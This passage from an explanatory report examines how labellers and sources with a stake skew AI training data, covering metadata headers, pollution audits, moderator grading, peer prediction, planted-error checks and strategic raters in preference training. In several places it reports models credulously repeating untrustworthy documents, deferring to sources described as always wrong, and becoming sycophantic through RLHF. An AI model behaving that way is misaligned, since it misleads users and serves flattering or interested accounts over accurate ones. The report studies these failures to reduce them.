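They aimed to make training more efficient. A model with 1.6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests. A model trained the usual way scored 55.7% with the same amount of data and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. The headers also changed the model's answers. It scored 60.9% on a test of common sense when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% when it began with the address of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts.

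After trying scrambled addresses, Gao and colleagues concluded that the header's main role is to group documents by source. It therefore doesn't need to be meaningful, and a pseudonym for each coder might work too. But it does seem to need detail. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with full web addresses on 60 billion tokens matched one given ordinary training on 100 billion, while quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that fine-grained quality scores also helped. By analogy, a header containing only "hospital record" would probably do little.

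Headers can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages with a known hidden structure and found that training with metadata made models worse at inferring that structure from short texts. A model trained with provenance headers might similarly be worse at recognising an interested author when the header is missing.

The method is practical for large models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model whose developers put the content type, language, domain and source before each training example. But all these experiments measured general ability or training speed, and none tested whether a header lets a model distinguish what an author was paid to write from what happened.

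### Asking for a source the data never contained

Suppose a developer trains a model on notes from both hospitals, each with a header that gives the hospital and the payment rule. Given B's header, the model will list the condition for only 15.6% of patients, because it learns to miss the cases that B misses.

The developer might therefore try a header that says "Hospital A, no extra payment". Ideally, the model would then combine A's 95% detection rate with B's 2% false-positive rate and list the condition for 20.6% of patients, which is almost right. But in the training data, every note from A came with the extra payment and every note from B came without it, so the developer can't tell from the data which differences between the hospitals are due to the payment. A model that ignored the payment field would list the condition for 31% of patients, and one that ignored the hospital field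 would list it for 15.6%. All three models would fit the training data equally well and answer the new prompt fluently.

The remedy is to find real notes with this combination. If some of A's patients had an insurer that paid nothing extra, the model could learn directly from their notes how A's staff describe those patients.

Invented sources sometimes work. Gao and colleagues made up the address factquizmaster.com, and using it raised a model's score on common-sense questions by 6 percentage points. The model had presumably learned from real quiz sites what kind of text follows such a name. But many documents answer quiz questions correctly, so this doesn't show that an invented source can correct an error found in all the documents. A header such as "impartial observer" could just produce text in the style of people who call themselves impartial, including an insurer's reviewer.

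### Learning which sources are accurate

Headers would be more useful if models could learn from the training data which sources to believe. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3 (giving it further training on a small dataset) on descriptions of 60 fictitious chatbots. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included descriptions that named no outlet and matched one of the two. The researchers varied how often these matched TechNews, then asked the model what the other 20 chatbots did.

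| Share of unattributed descriptions that matched TechNews | Share of the model's answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The model learned to repeat the more reliable outlet's version. The unattributed descriptions served as a check sample, and without them nothing in the training would have favored either outlet. The test covered only recall. When the researchers asked the model to behave as the more reliable outlet had described, early results were inconclusive.

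Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, asked whether a source's past accuracy affects how much a model learns from its new statements. They gave famous people meaningless aliases and fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on statements about who each alias referred to. Each statement began with one of two random strings, each representing a different source. The training data also included questions about the aliases, with answers that always agreed with the first source's statements and never with the second's.

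In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on statements about new aliases, without questions or answers. Its answers to questions about these aliases then matched the first source's statements more often than the second's. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it grew when the strings predicted accuracy more reliably. The effect disappeared in some tests when the person's name didn't come last in the statement. In one test, the model learned more from a source it had never seen before than from the one that had always been right.

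A source's good reputation seems to matter less than its record of accuracy within the training data. *Believe It or Not* (2025) fine-tuned models on artificial documents that asserted false facts, and varied their apparent source. The models learned the falsehoods about equally well whether the documents used well-known institutions, used invented ones or had no signs of credibility. So a developer probably shouldn't expect a model to discount a vendor's brochure during training just because the vendor's name is on it.

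### Sources in the prompt

A model can also meet an interested source after training, when a user gives it a police report to summarise. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, gave models documents about fictitious agencies, crimes and disasters, written in the style of sources that ranged from an encyclopedia to fan fiction. The instructions told the models to ignore untrustworthy documents. The test has three tasks:

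- **Ignoring a dubious source.** Only an untrustworthy document contained the answer, so the model should have said that it didn't know. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 repeated the document's figure at least 99% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but still repeated it 37% of the time for 4chan and 71% for fan fiction.
- **Resolving a contradiction.** A reliable document gave a different figure. GPT-4o failed to give the reliable figure in 10–34% of cases, depending on the pair of sources, while o4-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering, failed in only 1–7%.
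- **Writing a summary.** The model had to leave out facts that appeared only in the unreliable document. With fan fiction as that document, o3 let it influence about half of its summaries, and Gemini 2.5 Pro between 7% and 25%.

When asked, the models could identify which sources were better, but they often didn't use that judgement. In one case, Gemini described fan fiction as creative writing but still included a grant programme from the story in its summary. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that pretraining with metadata might help.

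These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may make fewer such mistakes. But a later study found no sign that gains in general ability were solving the problem. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models, up to GPT-5, for a number, then told them that a particular news site had given a different one. Over almost 670,000 trials with 132 sites, the models were barely more likely to change their answer further for the more reliable of two sites than for the less reliable one. A site's popularity affected them about twice as much as its reliability, though neither had much effect. Newer and larger models were better at moving towards true claims but no better at distinguishing between sources. Simple instructions, such as asking the model to rate the source first, improved some of the results.

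When models rank sources, they may do so by type. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models facing conflicting facts preferred governments to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media. This ranking could be dangerous with a police report on an officer's use of force, because it would put the department's account above that of the person arrested, although both have a stake.

### A predictor that is always wrong

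In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) tested whether models correctly use a source's stated accuracy. They gave small models from the open Qwen and Gemma families four-option multiple-choice questions. Each prompt named the option a predictor had chosen and said that the predictor was right with probability r and otherwise picked one of the three wrong options at random.

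If the suggested option is correct, the predictor names it with probability r. If another option is correct, the predictor names the suggested one with probability (1 − r)/3. By Bayes' rule, the suggestion should therefore multiply the option's odds by the ratio of these probabilities, 3r/(1 − r). When r is 25%, which is chance, the ratio is 1 and the suggestion should have no effect. Below 25%, it should make the option less likely, and at 0% it rules the option out.

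For an option that starts at 50%, the table compares this standard with how often the models chose the suggested option. Without a suggestion, both models chose that option about 49% of the time.

| Stated accuracy of the predictor | Correct probability, starting from 50% | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 79% | 73% |
| 5% | 14% | 84% | 71% |
| 25% | 50% | 85% | 72% |
| 95% | 98% | 94% | 75% |

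Both models moved towards the suggestions of a predictor that the prompt described as always wrong. They moved away from an option when the prompt said that a professor thought it was *not* the answer, but they failed to work out from the predictor's stated accuracy that they should do the same. They even moved slightly towards suggestions from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", though much less than towards those from the user's dog. Guo and colleagues also showed that rewarding a small artificial model for following hints makes it follow uninformative ones, which resembles how models can learn to agree with users.

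The models in this study had only about 2 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for leading systems. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) reports more varied behaviour. It attributed wrong answers to sources with a stated reliability of 20%, 50% or 90%, and measured how often models adopted them. Between the 20% and 90% levels, the rate rose from 1.3% to 58.6% for the version of Gemma tested and from 2.6% to 20.3% for Claude. Qwen3-32B adopted wrong answers at similar rates whether the source's stated reliability was low or high.

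### Unreliable sources and slanted ones

Most of these experiments treat reliability as one number for each source. Berglund and colleagues, for example, chose at random which outlet was right about each chatbot. An author with a stake makes errors in a particular direction, so one number can't fully describe the source's reliability, as in the example of the two hospitals.

| Records | Share correct at A | Share correct at B |
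|---|---|---|
| Condition coded | 61% | 90% |
| Condition not coded | 99% | 93% |
| All records | 87% | 92% |

A model that learned only each hospital's overall accuracy would always give more weight to B's records. It should do so when the hospitals code the condition, but A's records deserve more weight when the code is absent, because A searches so hard for the condition that its records without the code are nearly always correct. To use A's records well, a model has to account for what A gains from each statement.

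Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, come closest to testing this. They told models that someone had recommended a product or treatment, and varied both how close that person was to the listener and how much they would earn from the recommendation. They compared the models' judgements with those of an ideal listener, who assumes that the speaker tries to maximise

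λR_L + (1 − λ)R_S

Here R_L is what the listener gains, R_S is what the speaker gains, and λ is how much the speaker cares about the listener, from 0 to 1. The ideal listener infers from the recommendation what the option is probably worth. The recommendation is weak evidence if a selfish speaker would have made it anyway for the money, and by the same logic, a statement that costs its author money is strong evidence.

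In these simple scenarios, the answers of models that didn't use extended reasoning correlated strongly with the ideal listener's, at above 0.78. Reasoning models did worse, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.72. On 300 real sponsored advertisements from YouTube videos, the correlations fell below 0.2, partly because other details distracted the models from the speaker's incentives. Prompts that drew attention to the speaker's intentions and incentives improved the results substantially. Clinical notes are more like the advertisements than the simple scenarios, since they are long and rarely mention the payment, so a developer who knows the payment rule should put it in the prompt.

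Another option is to keep text from an interested source away from the model that makes the decision. *Under the Influence* (2026) found that AI agents trusted advisers too much and proposed splitting the work into separate queries. One query extracts the action the adviser recommends, another estimates the value of the situation that action would lead to, and a third chooses an action without seeing the advice. The system also keeps a running estimate of the adviser's intentions. For a hospital record, one query could extract the claimed diagnosis and another could judge it using only the laboratory results.

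An author's past accuracy can help a model judge a new statement only if it covers statements of that kind. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) showed six models the records of two fictitious river forecasters, one right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. All six favoured the better forecaster's new river forecasts. Five also gave more credence to that forecaster's claims about hidden natural causes, such as the cause of a fever, but hardly any more to claims about spirits. So models can limit trust by subject. When authors have a stake in what they write, models would also need to limit trust by incentive, because a medical coder who is right about every diagnosis that doesn't affect payment may still be wrong about those that do.

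A developer could test for this by adapting Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment. One source would make false statements only when a statement earned it money, and another would make just as many false statements at random. The developer would train a model on both, along with independent answers showing which statements were false, and then give it new paid and unpaid statements from each. A model that had learned only how reliable the sources were would treat the two sources alike, while one that had learned about the stake would treat the first source's unpaid statements as reliable and its paid ones as unreliable.

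## Paying and checking the people who write labels

A developer who is still collecting labels can estimate the effects of the label writers' stake and also change that stake by deciding who hires the writers, what their pay depends on and who checks their work. The best evidence that this works comes from pollution inspections in India.

### Auditors paid by the plants they inspected

Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in the state of Gujarat have had to submit yearly audits. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. At the plants that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied, the auditor was a private firm that the plant chose and paid. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* describes the two-year experiment they ran with the regulator to change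 this arrangement.

Some auditors were evidently leaving out readings and making up the numbers, even though the existing rules looked strict. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while taking all the readings at textile plants, which made up most of the sample, cost roughly 40,000 per plant.

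The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly chose about half of them for a reformed system. It differed from the old one in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
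4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system, whose auditors had no warning that this might happen. The researchers therefore had repeat readings from both groups. In the table, "just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum, and the dust readings come from boiler chimneys.

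| Readings | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust just under the limit, according to repeat visits | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| All pollutants within the limit, according to repeat visits | 55.7% | 61.5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of dust readings as above the limit, while repeat visits found 59% above it. The auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the repeat visits found, perhaps because inventing a reading just under the limit was cheaper than documenting a clean chimney.

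The last two rows give a minimum misreporting rate for the label "within the limit". Under the old system, at least 28.8 of every 84.5 such labels were false, or about a third. Under the reformed system, the minimum was about 8%. Duflo and colleagues describe this change as an 80% fall in false reports of compliance.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit when it worked under the reformed system, so better auditors don't explain the improvement.

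About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this, and capping the highest readings reduces the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. Duflo and colleagues think these plants cut pollution the most because the regulator mainly penalized extreme readings. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

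Reported pollution was 0.10 standard deviations higher at the reformed plants, although their true pollution fell. A model trained on both groups' audit reports would wrongly learn that the reformed plants polluted more than the others.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every reformed plant got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat visits, auditors could take the higher pay and still report inaccurately, and without random assignment, they would still want a reputation for leniency even if their work was checked. Some separate evidence supports accuracy pay. When it began, reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants and to earlier trends. But nobody randomised the timing, so something else that changed that year could have caused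 the jump. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the college staff might have started colluding with the auditors they checked.

A developer who wants labels for Hospital A's charts could copy most of this design by hiring outside coders, assigning them charts at random, paying them from the project's own budget and having someone else reread a fifth of the charts. If the developer used Hospital A's own coders and checked their work, those coders would still work for an employer that profits from the codes they assign.

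### Raters graded on a result they help to produce

Community Notes uses an algorithm to decide which notes are helpful, based on users' ratings. In September 2022, Twitter also began using those decisions to grade the raters. A rater's score rises when their rating matches a note's final status and falls when it doesn't. New contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes.

*Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reran the published algorithm on ratings from before and after this change. The share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and their average distance from the centre fell from 0.52 to 0.41. Existing raters moved further towards the majority than people who joined after the change, so new arrivals probably don't explain the whole shift. The share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial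 notes also fell, by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

The researchers see this as strategic conformity, in which people rate according to the result they expect. Their evidence that ratings drifted is stronger than their evidence of the motive. On one of their measures, the correlation between a rater's agreement with a note's viewpoint and the rating they gave it fell from 0.79 to 0.53 among 1,202 raters who were active before and after. The correlation would also fall if people stopped favouring their own side, which is what the platform wanted. Without an independent judgement of the notes, nobody can tell whether these raters became more timid or more fair. The platform also loosened its definition of a helpful note around the same time, and in October it began showing notes to all American users.

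Even so, the incentive to conform is real, and Alimohammadi and colleagues work out what it would do. In their model, a rater whose honest rating is r and who expects a final result of m reports

a = ρr + (1 − ρ)m

where ρ is the weight they give to their own view. Someone who would honestly rate a note at 0.2, but expects a result of 0.8 and weights the two equally, reports 0.5. The researchers prove that when ρ is below 1, the estimated helpfulness of at least some notes settles on the wrong value however many ratings arrive, because the expected result acts as a shared bias.

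The consensus may not represent most users. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) examined the public history of notes and ratings from 2021 to 2025 and found that unequal participation strongly affects the system.

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by how predictable they are, given their viewpoint and usual generosity, rather than by how often they match the result. A rater who consistently disagrees with the majority would keep their influence. On past data, this reduced the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by about 6%, and the median error by 28%. However, their guarantee assumes that people rate honestly, and a predictable rater can be wrong. Raters who always follow the same profitable rule are highly predictable, so this method would give them a lot of weight.

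### Truth, consensus and a moderator's accuracy score

A check measures consensus rather than truth if its standard would change when all the labellers changed their answers. The final status on Community Notes would have changed with the ratings, whereas the dust in the chimney in Gujarat would have stayed the same. Checking against consensus still catches people who click at random, because their answers often don't match the others', but it rewards any mistake that most labellers share.

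*The Trauma Floor*, Casey Newton's 2019 article for The Verge, describes how a Facebook contractor in Phoenix graded its moderators. Quality reviewers re-examined a sample of each moderator's decisions, Facebook staff checked some of the reviewers' decisions, and the target was 95% accuracy. A former reviewer told Newton that moderators had tried to intimidate him into changing his grades.

If the target is a judgement under Facebook's rules, a careful decision by the people who wrote the rules is a reasonable standard. The reviewer's decision is weaker evidence, because the reviewer is also guessing what Facebook would say and has to deal with an angry colleague. Suppose a moderator is 80% sure that a post breaks the rules, but thinks there is a 70% chance that the reviewer would leave it up. The moderator protects their score by leaving it up, and a developer who uses this decision as a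 label gets the moderator's prediction of the reviewer's opinion.

Such scores are also noisy. Suppose a reviewer checks 50 posts a week from a moderator who agrees with the reviewer 95% of the time in the long run. The moderator would still miss a 95% target in about 46% of weeks by chance. Someone whose job depends on the score has good reason to avoid decisions a reviewer might dispute.

Preference data for language models are harder still to check this way, because two careful people can prefer different answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model an annotator who judges a share of the items carefully and flips a coin on the rest. Suppose 60% of people prefer the first of two answers, and the annotator and the expert who checks the labels are each as likely as anyone else to prefer it. A careful annotator then agrees with the expert 52% of the time (0.6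 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), and one who flips a coin agrees 50% of the time, so the expert can hardly distinguish them.

Liu and colleagues calculate that, for three of the four preference datasets they examined, an expert would need to inspect between 100 and 500 items to assess one annotator with reasonable confidence, even under optimistic assumptions. An annotator might produce 1,000 labels a week, so the expert would be redoing a large part of the work. The company would also need a way to assess the expert.

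One suggested check is to show annotators some items twice without telling them. A careful person usually gives the same answer both times, while someone guessing between two labels does so only half the time. The check doesn't require knowing the right answer. It tests attention but not honesty, since a coder whose hospital is paid for a certain code could enter that code both times.

### Hidden questions with known answers

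Developers can come closer to checking labels against the truth by mixing in questions whose answers they already know, often called gold or golden questions. They pay a bonus to annotators who get enough of them right. According to *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), these questions must meet two conditions. Their answers have to be clear, because a wrong answer to an ambiguous question may be an honest difference of opinion. They also have to look like the other questions, or annotators will make an effort only on those they recognize as golden.

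The researchers tried this with 90 annotators on Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. Some hidden questions were ordinary-looking pairs of answers where a reward model was very confident about which was better. Others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". The ordinary-looking questions were better than the instructions at separating good annotators from bad ones. They produced a larger gap in accuracy on the rest of the work between people who got every hidden question right and people who missed at least one.

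A few dozen hidden questions may not be enough to make an annotator's result predictable, because annotators adjust their effort to the test. If their effort were fixed and comfortably above the pass mark, the uncertainty about whether they will pass would shrink exponentially as the number of questions n grows. But when the test is long, someone well above the pass mark is almost sure to get the bonus, so they can relax a little and still pass. They keep relaxing until they are close to the pass mark, where the result is uncertain again. The company can move the pass mark to keep effort at the level it wants, but Liu and colleagues prove that the variance of the pass-or-fail result then falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n).

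Suppose that at the faster rate, with fixed effort, the first 100 questions cut the variance to a tenth. Going from 100 to 400 would then divide it by another 1,000, compared with only about 2.3 at the slower rate. This uncertainty costs the company money because annotators who dislike risk want more pay when the bonus is unpredictable. *How Humans Help LLMs* finds that pay which rises steadily with the score works better than a single pass mark. Under steadily rising pay, the company's shortfall relative to one that could observe quality directly shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

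A more basic weakness of hidden questions is that they need clear answers, while a stake mostly affects doubtful cases. A coder from Hospital A could answer every clear chart correctly, collect the bonus and still give the paid code to all the borderline patients. To catch this, the developer would need to include some borderline charts whose answers had been settled by a blood test or by outside readers. Choosing questions by a reward model's confidence carries a similar risk, because a model trained on the choices of raters with a stake may be confident about the answers those raters wanted.

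### Paying people when nobody knows the answer

Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, pays each labeller according to how well their label predicts someone else's. Paying people to agree would be simpler, but it penalizes honest reports of anything unusual. Suppose 20% of patients have a condition that is hard to spot, and each labeller notices it in half of the patients who have it and wrongly sees it in 5% of those who don't. A labeller who sees the condition should expect a second labeller to report it only 37% of the time, so a labeller paid for matching would earn more on average by writing "no".

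Peer prediction avoids this by having the developer make the prediction. The developer calculates the probability q that the second reader will say "yes", given what the first reader reported. The payment is then based on how accurate q turns out to be, for example

payment = $10 × (1 − (y − q)²)

where y is 1 if the second reader says "yes" and 0 if they say "no". A formula like this is called a proper scoring rule, because its expected value is highest when q is the true probability. The first reader can therefore do no better than to give the developer the report that leads to the right q.

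Suppose an easier condition affects 20% of patients, and each reader sees it in 90% of the sick and 5% of the well. After a "yes" from the first reader, q is 74.5%, and after a "no" it is 7.2%. If the second reader is honest, the first reader's expected payments are as follows.

| What the first reader sees | Reports "yes" | Reports "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of the condition | $8.10 | $3.56 |
| No signs of it | $4.80 | $9.33 |

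A false report costs the reader $4.54 in either direction. The scheme also pays a little for effort. An honest reader earns $9.06 per chart on average, and one who writes "no" on every chart without opening it earns $8.06. If the time it takes to read a chart properly is worth more than $1 to the reader, the developer has to raise the payments.

This works only if the developer knows how common the condition is and how often readers err, and the readers hold the same beliefs about both. The readers' errors must also be independent given the patient's true state, and seeing the condition must change what a reader expects others to see. Even then, honest reporting is only one possible outcome. If all the readers agree to write "no" on every chart, each earns $9.95 per chart, which is more than they would earn for honest work.

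Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, doesn't require the developer to know these probabilities. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. Their score is

log(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ log(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

In the first part, k is the answer the person chose, x̄ₖ is the share of people who chose it, and ȳₖ is the geometric average of everyone's predictions for that share. This part rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second part, which has a positive weight α, rewards accurate predictions and is highest when the person's predicted shares yⱼ equal the actual shares x̄ⱼ.

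Suppose a large group judges whether a chart supports a diagnosis. In this group, 40% answer "yes", though the average prediction was 25%, and 60% answer "no", though the average prediction was 73%. With natural logarithms, the first part of the score is +0.47 for "yes" and −0.20 for "no", so the minority answer scores higher. The method encourages honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as a sample of what others think. Someone who thinks the chart supports the diagnosis will expect this view to be more common than others predict, and will therefore expect an honest answer to score best.

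Prelec's result requires a large group whose members start with the same beliefs, and in which people who share an opinion draw the same conclusions about what the others think. Hospital coders and insurance reviewers are unlikely to meet those conditions. The result also assumes that people care only about their score.

That last assumption is the problem for all three schemes. They pay a careful reader more than a careless one, but they prevent a deliberate false label only if the reader loses more by writing it than they gain elsewhere. Suppose that, in the example of the easier condition, the hospital gives the reader $20 for each extra code. The reader would lose $4.54 by writing a false "yes" but gain $20. To make the honest answer worth more, the developer would have to multiply all the payments by about 4.4. If the reader stood to gain $500, the top payment would have to exceed $1,100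 per chart. Hidden questions would cost the developer no less. If 5% of charts are tests and a right answer earns $10, a reader who writes a false label loses only 50 cents on average, even if they can't recognise the tests.

Paying for accuracy may not work on someone who wants to steer a model for political or commercial reasons. And if both readers in a peer-prediction scheme have the same stake, they can write the paid code on every chart and earn $9.35 each time, on top of what the hospital gives them. It is usually cheaper to start by finding labelers whose income doesn't depend on the answer, as the Gujarat researchers did. Accuracy pay can then be used to make them careful, which is easier than offsetting a stake.

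### When an AI suggests the label first

Many annotators now start from an AI system's suggestion and correct it where necessary. This makes it harder to use pay to motivate careful work, because someone who accepts every suggestion will usually be right. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on what they call the human-AI contracting paradox: as AI becomes more reliable, organisations may find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee it. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction.

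Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, set out the general problem. Suppose the AI is wrong with probability p, and an annotator who makes an effort e catches a share q(e) of its mistakes. The final label is correct with probability

1 − p(1 − q(e))

If the AI's suggested label has only a small chance p of being wrong, the final label will probably be correct whether or not the annotator checks it. Suppose checking a suggestion takes effort the annotator values at 10 cents and catches every mistake. A bonus R for each correct label then makes checking worthwhile only if R × p is at least 10 cents. The bonus has to be at least $1 if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, $10 if it is wrong 1% of the time, and $100 if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. The developer pays nearly all of this money for labels that the AI got right by itself.

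Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment formula based only on accuracy, the cost of sustaining a given level of effort grows without limit as p approaches zero. This includes payments based on ordinary hidden questions, where the AI's suggestion is also usually right, and bonuses for agreeing with other annotators. With the best formula, the cost might grow only as fast as the logarithm of 1/p, which is much slower than 1/p but still unlimited.

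Their remedy is to plant errors in a random share ρ of tasks, which they call sentinel tasks. In these tasks, the developer shows the annotator a wrong suggestion and pays a bonus b if the annotator corrects it. The annotator's expected gain from checking is then at least ρ × b, however good the AI is. With errors planted in 5% of tasks, a $2 bonus is worth 10 cents per task on average, which is enough to make checking worthwhile in the example above. The bonus costs the developer about 10 cents per label instead of $10 or $100.

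The annotator must not be able to recognise a planted error without doing the check. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the AI's output to resemble its natural mistakes, or reusing real mistakes that someone has already corrected. Reused mistakes are harder to spot, but the developer needs a stock of them. The developer also has to leave the planted tasks out of the final dataset, or correct for them.

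In tests on a political survey and a protein dataset, the method cost roughly 70–80% less than the alternatives for the same precision. But the annotators were simulated to behave according to the model, so the tests don't show how real people would respond.

The model also assumes that annotators care only about pay and effort, but a coder at Hospital A would also care whether an error raises or lowers the hospital's payment. An overall score could hide this bias, because a coder who catches every error that costs the hospital money and none of the others might still look reasonably careful. The developer should plant errors of both kinds in copies of charts, so that no false diagnosis reaches a real patient's record, and compare how often the coder catches each kind. Carelessness would lower both rates by similar amounts if the errors were equally hard to spot, whereas a stake in the hospital's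 payment would lower only the rate for errors that raise it.

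## Preference data from raters with a stake in the model's answers

Planted errors and hidden test questions work only where someone knows the right answer, and comparisons between two answers from a language model often have no right answer. If one answer advises a worried user to see a therapist and the other suggests more sleep and exercise, sensible people could prefer either. A rater who works as a therapist can choose the answer recommending therapy every time without writing anything a checker could call false. Those choices also affect answers nobody rated, because the developer uses the raters' choices to score every answer the model might give.

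### From choices to scores

The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability P that a rater prefers the first of two answers as P = 1/(1 + e^−(r₁−r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the reward model's scores for the first and second answers. P depends only on the gap between the scores, which the developer can recover from the raters' choices as r₁ − r₂ = log(P/(1 − P)). If the raters split evenly, the gap is zero.

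Suppose disinterested raters would split evenly between two answers, but one rater in ten gains from one of them and always picks it. That answer then gets 55% of the choices, and the gap is log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20.

The developer next trains the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. (The usual name for the whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.) Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the ideal result as

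new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(βr)

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. If the original model gave the two answers equally often, the new one gives the favoured answer 55% of the time when β is 1, 73% when β is 5 and 88% when β is 10. A tenth of the raters can therefore largely settle a question on which everyone else was evenly divided.

### What raters can gain

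Some raters may want the model to share their views. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies in which people changed their behaviour to teach an AI system the habits they wanted it to have. Participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, each experiment had roughly 200–300 participants and the payouts were only $1 to $6. Deciding on an offer is quite different from comparing two chatbot answers, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But the studies suggest that people can have a stake in influencing a model even when they have no employer or cause to serve.

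Users who rate answers to their own questions have a different reason to favor one answer over another. Someone who asks whether they were right to stop speaking to their sister may prefer to hear that they were. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) suggests that this is because people value seeing themselves as generous and morally upstanding, and an agreeable answer supports that view without requiring them to change anything.

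Experts may have a stake when they rate advice about their own profession. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025) asked 43 licensed Swedish-speaking clinicians, nearly all of them psychologists, to compare pairs of answers to readers' questions from a newspaper advice column, one by the column's expert and one by OpenAI's GPT-4. The clinicians guessed the author correctly only 45% of the time, no better than chance, and rated GPT-4's answers higher for emotional empathy. Yet they rated answers they *believed* an expert had written 3.75 out of 5 for scientific quality, compared with 2.93 for those they attributed to AI, and 94% preferred the answer they took to be the expert's.

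That could be loyalty to the profession, or clinicians may have liked an answer first and then concluded that a colleague had written it. The researchers didn't assign the supposed authorship at random, so the study can't separate these explanations. A developer could separate them by labelling the same answer "expert" for half the clinicians and "AI" for the rest.

### Exaggeration and the median

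A rater who wants to influence a model has a reason to exaggerate whenever the developer averages people's answers. Suppose three raters score how strongly a model should warn users about a risky diet, on a scale from 1 to 10, and the model uses the mean. The raters want scores of 2, 4 and 6. If they all answer honestly, the mean is 4. If the rater who wants 6 reports 10 instead, the mean rises to 5.3, which is much closer to 6.

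The other raters can exaggerate too. If the rater who wants 2 and the one who wants 4 both report 1, the mean returns to 4, and no one can improve their own result by changing their report. The warning has the right strength, but the labels are now 1, 1 and 10, which are useless to anyone who wants to know what the raters thought.

If the ratings are combined by taking the median, the middle value, a rater gains nothing by exaggerating. When the rater who wants 6 reports 10, the median of 2, 4 and 10 is still 4. That rater could move it only by reporting a number below 4, which would make the warning weaker. But the median doesn't protect against a stake that most raters share. If two of the three work for a company that sells treatment for eating disorders and both truthfully report that they want a strength of 9, the median is 9.

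### Strategyproof training

Real preference training involves many features of an answer at once, and the developer has to infer people's wishes from comparisons. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) ask whether training can remove raters' incentive to lie in that setting.

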